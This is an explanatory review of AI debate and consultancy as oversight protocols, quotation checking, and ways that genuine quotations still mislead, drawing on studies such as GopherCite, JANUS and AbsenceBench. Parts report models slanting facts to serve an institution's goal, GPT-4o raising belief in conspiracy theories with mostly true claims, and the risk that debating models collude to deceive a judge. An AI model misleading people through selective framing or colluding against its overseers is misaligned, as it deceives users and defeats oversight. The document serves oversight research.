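The advisers themselves put the "v" tags around their evidence, and in earlier experiments the "v" stood for "verified". In some tests with model judges, evidence counted as verified under the judge's prompt if it came with a web address, even though an address doesn't show that the quoted words are on the page.

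A string search would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the sources were search results whose short excerpts GPT-4o had expanded. A quotation could match the stored text exactly without appearing on the original web page. The researchers also deliberately included sources with misinformation, which a string search can't detect.

The 10-point gap between the protocols may be partly because the debates had better judges with more practice. Judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. However, judges' accuracy before seeing any arguments was only slightly higher in the debates.

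*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy on programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. The judge had no quotations to check but could test the critic's reasons against the problem. Debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

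Debate doesn't help every judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

### Does assigning the wrong answer make consultancy look worse?

In the experiments by Michael, Khan and Rahman and their colleagues, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer about half the time. A real AI adviser is usually right more often than that, so these experiments may make consultancy look less effective than it is. Kenton and colleagues say consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. This matters for everyday use because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is effectively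 the judge in a consultancy.

A short calculation shows how much the assignment matters. Let *a* be the share of consultants with the correct answer, *R* the judge's accuracy when the consultant is right and *W* the judge's accuracy when the consultant is wrong. Overall accuracy is then

*aR* + (1 − *a*)*W*.

The published figures give these estimates:

| | Michael et al., human advisers | Rahman et al. |
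|---|---|---|
| *R*, consultant is right | About 88% | 84% |
| *W*, consultant is wrong | 60% | 37% |
| Accuracy in debates | 84% | 70% |
| Consultancy matches debate when *a* is | About 86% | About 70% |

(The 88% assumes that exactly half of the consultants had the correct answer.)

If consultants were right 90% of the time, consultancy would have the higher overall accuracy in both studies. But a judge who accepted every answer without reading anything would be right 90% of the time, more often than judges using either protocol. High accuracy with a good adviser therefore reflects the adviser's quality and doesn't show that the judge can catch its mistakes.

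Kenton and colleagues tested this by looking only at consultancies in which the consultant defended the answer it would have given anyway, which they call open consultancy. On the tasks with articles, the consultant's own answer was correct 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall than in the equivalent form of debate. But when the AI's own answer was wrong, judges noticed much more often in debate than in consultancy, though they also rejected more correct answers.

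In the same test, judges caught fewer wrong answers when the consultant had chosen them than when the researchers had assigned them. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the questions a model gets wrong on its own are harder than average. Assigning answers may therefore make consultancy look better in one respect, by exaggerating how easily judges catch wrong answers, even though it also exaggerates how often consultants are wrong.

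Michael and colleagues chose the half-and-half split to represent the worst case of training a model on human approval. If people can't tell true answers from false ones, that training may teach a model to sound right whether or not it is. The judge's accuracy with wrong answers matters most for assessing that case.

Elasky and colleagues avoid the objection by never forcing a model to defend an answer it didn't choose. The proposer argues for its own solution, and the critic is free to agree. In the three pairs where debate helped, it raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often. So an independent critic can help even when the comparison is fair to consultancy.

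Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than just summarising them. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. With only five pairs, these conditions are a hypothesis, but they are easy to test before relying on a debate.

### What verification and the opponent each contribute

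Checking quotations with a string search stops an adviser from inventing them. A case can still mislead when every quotation in it is real, because the search can't find evidence that the adviser left out. An opponent can supply that evidence and can also say when a quotation is fake, but without a string search the judge has only one adviser's word against the other's.

In both experiments with human judges and verified quotations, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The same verification rules applied to debate and consultancy, so the difference is the benefit of having an opponent when half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer. These experiments did not measure the benefit of verification, because none of them compared checked quotations with unchecked ones.

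Most of the benefit of having an opponent may come from the opponent's first statement. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after one or two rounds. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals changed nothing. Human judges may need more rounds. In a quarter of the wrongly judged debates that Michael and colleagues studied, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could respond to the other.

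A product that answers questions about documents may therefore not need a full debate. A second model can run the separate search for contrary evidence recommended earlier for displays, and software can check its quotation the same way it checks the first model's. If the second model finds nothing, the display should say "No opposing passage found" and not imply that none exists. A different model is better for this search, since two copies of the same one may overlook the same passage. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* warns that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

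A developer can measure how much the quotation labels and the opposing adviser each help judges by showing them the same questions in four versions, with one adviser or two and with or without labels. Some of the wrong answers should rest on invented quotations, and others on genuine quotations with a decisive passage left out. The labels should help mainly with invented quotations, and the opponent with omissions. If adding the opponent doesn't help judges catch omissions, the developer can then check whether the opponent found the missing passage.

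## Accurate quotations that still mislead

Leaving out evidence is only one way to mislead a reader with genuine quotations. *RCMN* (2026), which presents a scheme for classifying misleading public statements, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence and context warrant. By this definition, a message can mislead even if every statement in it is true.

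People misled readers this way long before AI. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that counted how many focus groups other researchers had used. The study recommended no particular number, but a later paper cited it as recommending three. The researchers who ran the study checked 205 articles that referred to it and found that about half had turned its description into a recommendation.

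### Six misuses and five checks

The invented document is long enough to show the main types of misuse:

| Misuse | Claim | Quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping out a negation | The drug helped to reduce pain in patients over 60 | "reduce pain in patients over 60" |
| Joining distant words | The drug reduced pain in patients over 60 | "The drug reduced pain in … patients over 60." |
| Presenting reported speech as the source's own view | The drug relieved pain in every patient | "the drug relieved pain in every patient" |
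| Widening the result | The drug reduces pain in people | "The drug reduced pain in mice." |
| Omitting contrary evidence | The drug reduced pain in mice | "The drug reduced pain in mice." |
| Quoting a withdrawn statement | A press release said the drug relieved pain in every patient | "An early press release said the drug relieved pain in every patient" |

In the fifth row, suppose the user asked whether the drug might help a 70-year-old, and the AI mentioned only the mice.

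The next table shows the results of five checks on each example. "Passes" means the check finds no problem. "Exposed" means the software shows the missing words, but the reader still has to notice that they conflict with the claim.

| Misuse | String search | Sentence pointer | Entailment, quotation alone | Entailment, whole document | Opponent who has read the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped negation | Passes | Exposed | Uncertain | Caught | Quotes all of S3 |
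| Distant words joined | Depends on the ellipsis rule | Exposed | Passes | Caught | Quotes S2 and S3 in full |
| Reported speech | Passes | Exposed | Passes | Caught | Quotes all of S4 |
| Widened result | Passes | Passes | Probably caught | Probably caught | Points to "mice" and quotes S3 |
| Contrary evidence omitted | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Quotes S3 |
| Withdrawn statement | Passes | Exposed | Passes | Depends on the instructions | Quotes the end of S4 |

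Some of these entries need explaining:

- **Cropped negation, quotation alone.** The words "reduce pain in patients over 60" don't say what reduced the pain, or whether anything did. A strict checker should reject them as evidence, but a lenient one may fill the gaps from the claim.
- **Distant words joined, string search.** A search for one continuous string rejects the quotation, but the looser ellipsis rule described earlier lets it through.
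- **Widened result, both entailment tests.** The quotation says "mice" and the claim says "people", so a checker has what it needs to object. However, current models are bad at identifying this type of error, as the next experiment shows.
- **Withdrawn statement, whole document.** The claim is literally true, because the press release did say this. A checker that tests only entailment will accept it. One with instructions to reject claims that leave out important context should not.

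The omitted human trial is the only example that passes all four automatic checks. The claim is true, S2 entails it, and nothing in the document contradicts it. The answer still misleads because it leaves out the trial, and none of the checks covers the answer as a whole.

The pointer exposes the withdrawn statement only because the withdrawal is in the same sentence. The last column holds only if the opponent finds the right passage, which debaters in the experiments often failed to do.

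### GopherCite on TruthfulQA: supported but false

A quotation can also represent its source fairly and support a false claim, as many of GopherCite's did in the 2022 test on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite false answers. Raters judged each answer once with its quotation, for plausibility and support, and once without it, next to examples of correct and incorrect answers, for truthfulness and informativeness. Menick and colleagues compared the results with those of Gopher, the underlying model, which gave no quotations:

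| | Gopher | GopherCite |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible and supported | – | 59.3% |
| Truthful | 31.0% | 22.4% |
| Informative | 82.2% | 96.9% |
| Truthful and informative | 21.2% | 22.2% |

At least 37% of GopherCite's answers were therefore plausible and supported but not truthful (59.3 − 22.4). Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*, in which firemen do that. The raters marked the answer as supported, although their comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true.

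Accurate quotations can mislead partly because a system that has to quote something favours claims that somebody has written down. Few pages state that real firemen don't burn down houses with books in them, or that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings. But GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because it could quote an article debunking the myth that they use only 10%.

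A current model would probably not mistake a novel for a report, but it could still treat sales material as a reliable source when there are no other pages on the subject.

### Can current models recognise a misleading citation?

Liu and colleagues built a dataset of 1,453 scientific citations, each pairing a sentence that cites a paper with the passage it relies on. The passage supports the sentence in 504 of them, and the other 949 contain one of nine types of error. The researchers made most of the errors by altering correct citations, for instance by changing a finding about Twitter into one about all social media. They then asked eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to label each citation as correct or name the type of error.

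If any error label counts as a warning, the models did well, with macro-F1 between 92% and 97%. They were much worse at saying what was wrong:

| Type of error | Examples in the dataset | F1 for naming it |
|---|---|---|
| The passage contains no support | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Wrong number | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Result made too general | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
| Result made too narrow | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
| The passage supports only part of the sentence | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |

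(These scores are for models that could reason before answering.)

A wrong label does little harm if the model still warns the reader. But the eight models' high average macro-F1, 94.5%, doesn't show that they do, because nearly half of the errors were of the easiest type. A checker could score 94.6% while accepting all 74 over-generalised citations as correct, if it made no other mistakes. Anyone buying or building a checker should therefore ask how often it accepts each type of error.

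This test is also easier than real use in one respect. Liu and colleagues gave the models the relevant passage, so the models never had to search the rest of a paper for text that changed the passage's meaning.

People also find these cases hard to classify. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people and language models labeled the tactics used in persuasive conversations, and both groups agreed least about statements that were technically true but misleading. In one of the paper's analyses, such statements were associated with 1.58 times the odds of successful persuasion, so they are worth catching even if raters disagree about them.

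### How models use true facts when they have a goal

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tests whether models leave out inconvenient facts when they work for someone with an interest in the answer. In each of its 160 scenarios, a person has to make a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and there are three facts in favour and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once in the role of an institution that wanted, for example, more customers.

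The models rarely dropped unfavourable facts. The goal widened the gap between the shares of favourable and unfavourable facts in the summary by at most 3 percentage points, with Llama 3.1 8B, and didn't change it for GPT-5.4. Instead, the goal changed the order and wording of the facts. With DeepSeek v4 in thinking mode, the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came before the unfavourable one rose by 17 percentage points. All 12 configurations also described the facts in terms that suited the goal, such as calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". A string search or an entailment test would catch little of this.

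The reassuring result on omissions may not apply to quotations. The facts averaged about ten words each, so a summary could easily include all six, but a system that quotes two sentences from a forty-page report has to leave out nearly everything.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured how far mostly true statements can mislead people. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue for or against it. When GPT-4o argued for the theory, belief in it rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment with 818 people, GPT-4o had to support the theory using only accurate arguments, and belief rose by 4.6 points.

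The rule removed more than half of the effect, partly because the model now declined to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations. Automatic fact-checking still rated 5.9% of the model's claims as false, but belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model emphasised suggestive facts, left out context and placed true statements side by side to imply a false conclusion.

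Requiring verbatim quotations probably has a similar effect, making a false case harder to argue but not impossible.

### Why omissions are harder to check

Software can prove that a quotation is present by finding one match in the source, which anyone can confirm in seconds. Proving that nothing relevant is missing is harder, because the software would have to check every unquoted passage and show that none of them would change the reader's conclusion.

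Relevance depends on the question, so assessing it takes judgement, which a string search doesn't require. The dose in S1, for example, matters to someone asking about an overdose, but not to someone asking whether the drug works.

Passages can also matter only when read together. One page may say that all the successful patients came from a single clinic, and another may say that the clinic's records were unreliable. A 300-sentence report contains 44,850 pairs of sentences to check for such combinations.

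False alarms also add up. If a checker has an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each irrelevant sentence, it has a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a 300-sentence report.

A quotation can also mislead by omitting evidence that isn't in the quoted document. Menick and colleagues give the example of quoting a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. Searching the study would not reveal those failed replications.

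Language models can struggle to notice what has been left out of a text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could list the lines removed from a text when they had both the original and the shortened copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average F1 score, 71.2%. When three models had to find inserted lines in poems instead, they scored about 99.5%. Adding a placeholder wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss gaps because their attention mechanism works by looking up pieces of text, and a gap contains nothing to look up. Newer models may be much better at this simple comparison, but a related problem persists in more realistic tests.

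In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that write medical notes from recorded consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a complete note and a copy that omitted, added or altered one fact. A reviewing model read the transcript and scored the notes. Across eight ways of asking, it scored the faulty copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact was added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one was omitted, compared with 50% for guessing.

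In practice there is only one note to review, and the reviewing model has to decide whether to flag it:

| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the note is accurate and complete | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Ask for a score eight times and average | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts in the transcript, then check each against the note in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
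| The same procedure in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking "is anything missing?" barely separated incomplete notes from complete ones. Listing the facts first turned one vague question into many specific ones, such as "does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" The single prompt also let the model reason before answering, unlike the two methods at the top of the table, so the list may not explain all of the gain. A Gemini model did better without a list, flagging about 20% of incomplete notes and less than 4% of complete ones.

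Even the best method missed most omissions. Both versions of the list also failed when a fact missing from one section of the note appeared in another, such as a finding left out of the examination section but mentioned in the conclusion. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-written messages in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of omissions, and a similar share of other errors.

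### What each remedy costs and misses

**Whole-sentence quotations** are the easiest remedy. Pointers provide them automatically, and they reveal negations and attributions that were cropped out, as well as fragments that were joined. Readers have only a few more words to read. But a whole sentence can still mislead out of context. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) examined summaries made of sentences copied from the source and identified five types of problem, including wrong or missing references and broken links between sentences. For example, if S3 appeared after a sentence about a rival drug, readers would think "it" meant the rival.

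A developer who needs shorter quotations can compare the meaning of each fragment with that of its full sentence. In *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, Song, Song and colleagues (2023) tried something similar by training a model to detect headlines whose quotation doesn't match the meaning of any quotation in the article.

**Displaying the text around a quotation** lets readers see what a word like "it" refers to, but gives them more to read for every claim and won't include a qualification that is twenty pages away.

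*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) treats missing context as a problem only if adding it would change the verdict on the claim. A developer can adapt this test to decide how much context a quotation needs, but should check whether the added context would change the answer to the user's question. For example, if a user asks whether a drug might help a 70-year-old, the quotation "The drug reduced pain in mice" needs context about the human trial, because the trial changes the answer even though the quotation is still true.

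**A required search for contradicting passages** is the remedy most directly aimed at omissions. The results for medical notes suggest a procedure:

1. Before reading the answer, a model lists the findings in the source that bear on the user's question, including limitations and corrections. It gives a quotation for each.
2. Software checks that every quotation is in the source.
3. For each finding, a model decides whether the answer mentions it.
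4. For each one that is missing, a model decides whether it would change the answer to the user's question.
5. The display shows those that would.

For the question about the 70-year-old, the list would include S3, and the third step would show that the answer doesn't mention it. A system can create the list without seeing the answer, so the answer's framing can't influence the list.

This requires at least one more pass over the source per question. In the medical tests, the version with separate steps cost about ten times as much per note as the single prompt, although its flags named the missing fact.

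A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing decisive is missing. Suppose 20% of answers leave out something decisive, and the search does as well as the single prompt did, catching 36.9% of those answers and wrongly flagging 6.2% of the rest. Then 14% of the answers it doesn't flag would still have a decisive omission.

If the contrary evidence is in another document, the system has to search beyond the quoted document. *Latent Causal Void* (2026), a method for detecting misinformation, compares an article with related sources and writes out the fact the article leaves out. This can work only if the search retrieves a source that contains the fact.

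**Source-quality rules** can reduce false claims like those GopherCite supported with novels and slogans. A system could exclude retracted papers, label fiction, satire and advertising, and show publication dates. These labels are easy to display, but someone has to keep them up to date. A strict list of approved sources is less practical. Menick and colleagues point out that even Wikipedia contains errors, and that no list would cover every subject people ask about. Source-quality rules also assess whole documents, so they can miss a false sentence in a reliable one. The document in the invented example might be a reliable report and still contain the false statement from the press release.

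**A second system rewarded for finding omissions** can in principle catch all six misuses in the table. Menick and colleagues suggested such an adversary in 2022. Some evidence suggests that it protects people who start with the right answer. In the experiment on COVID-19 claims by Rahman and colleagues, judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Judges with sceptical views showed no clear difference between the two.

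The cost is that arguments against a correct answer can also persuade people. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people check claims with different kinds of help. Some read a single explanation from ChatGPT, some read one explanation for each side, and others read passages from Wikipedia:

| | One explanation | Both sides | Passages only |
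|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the single explanation was right | 87% | 73% | 79% |
| Accuracy when the single explanation was wrong | 35% | 56% | 54% |

At these rates, showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the AI's single explanation is right less than 60% of the time. It was right 78% of the time in this study, and current models are usually more accurate. Showing both sides worked no better than showing the passages, though reading the passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, versus one minute for a single explanation.

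ChatGPT sometimes invented facts to support the wrong side, such as ranking a baseball manager third in career wins instead of fifth. Checking the second system's quotations would prevent some of this, but that system could still misuse genuine quotations. For example, if the first system correctly answered that a drug didn't help patients over 60, the second could object by quoting "the drug relieved pain in every patient".

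The reward therefore can't depend only on whether the critic changed a rater's mind, since that would reward misleading objections as much as good ones. Si and colleagues could tell the two apart because they knew which claims were true. In training, a developer can use questions with known answers, though these may not resemble the ones users ask. Alternatively, the developer can have someone read the full source and judge whether each objection was fair, but this is slow and expensive, so the developer could do it only for a sample. The critic should also lose points for quoting irrelevant passages, or it will learn to quote everything.
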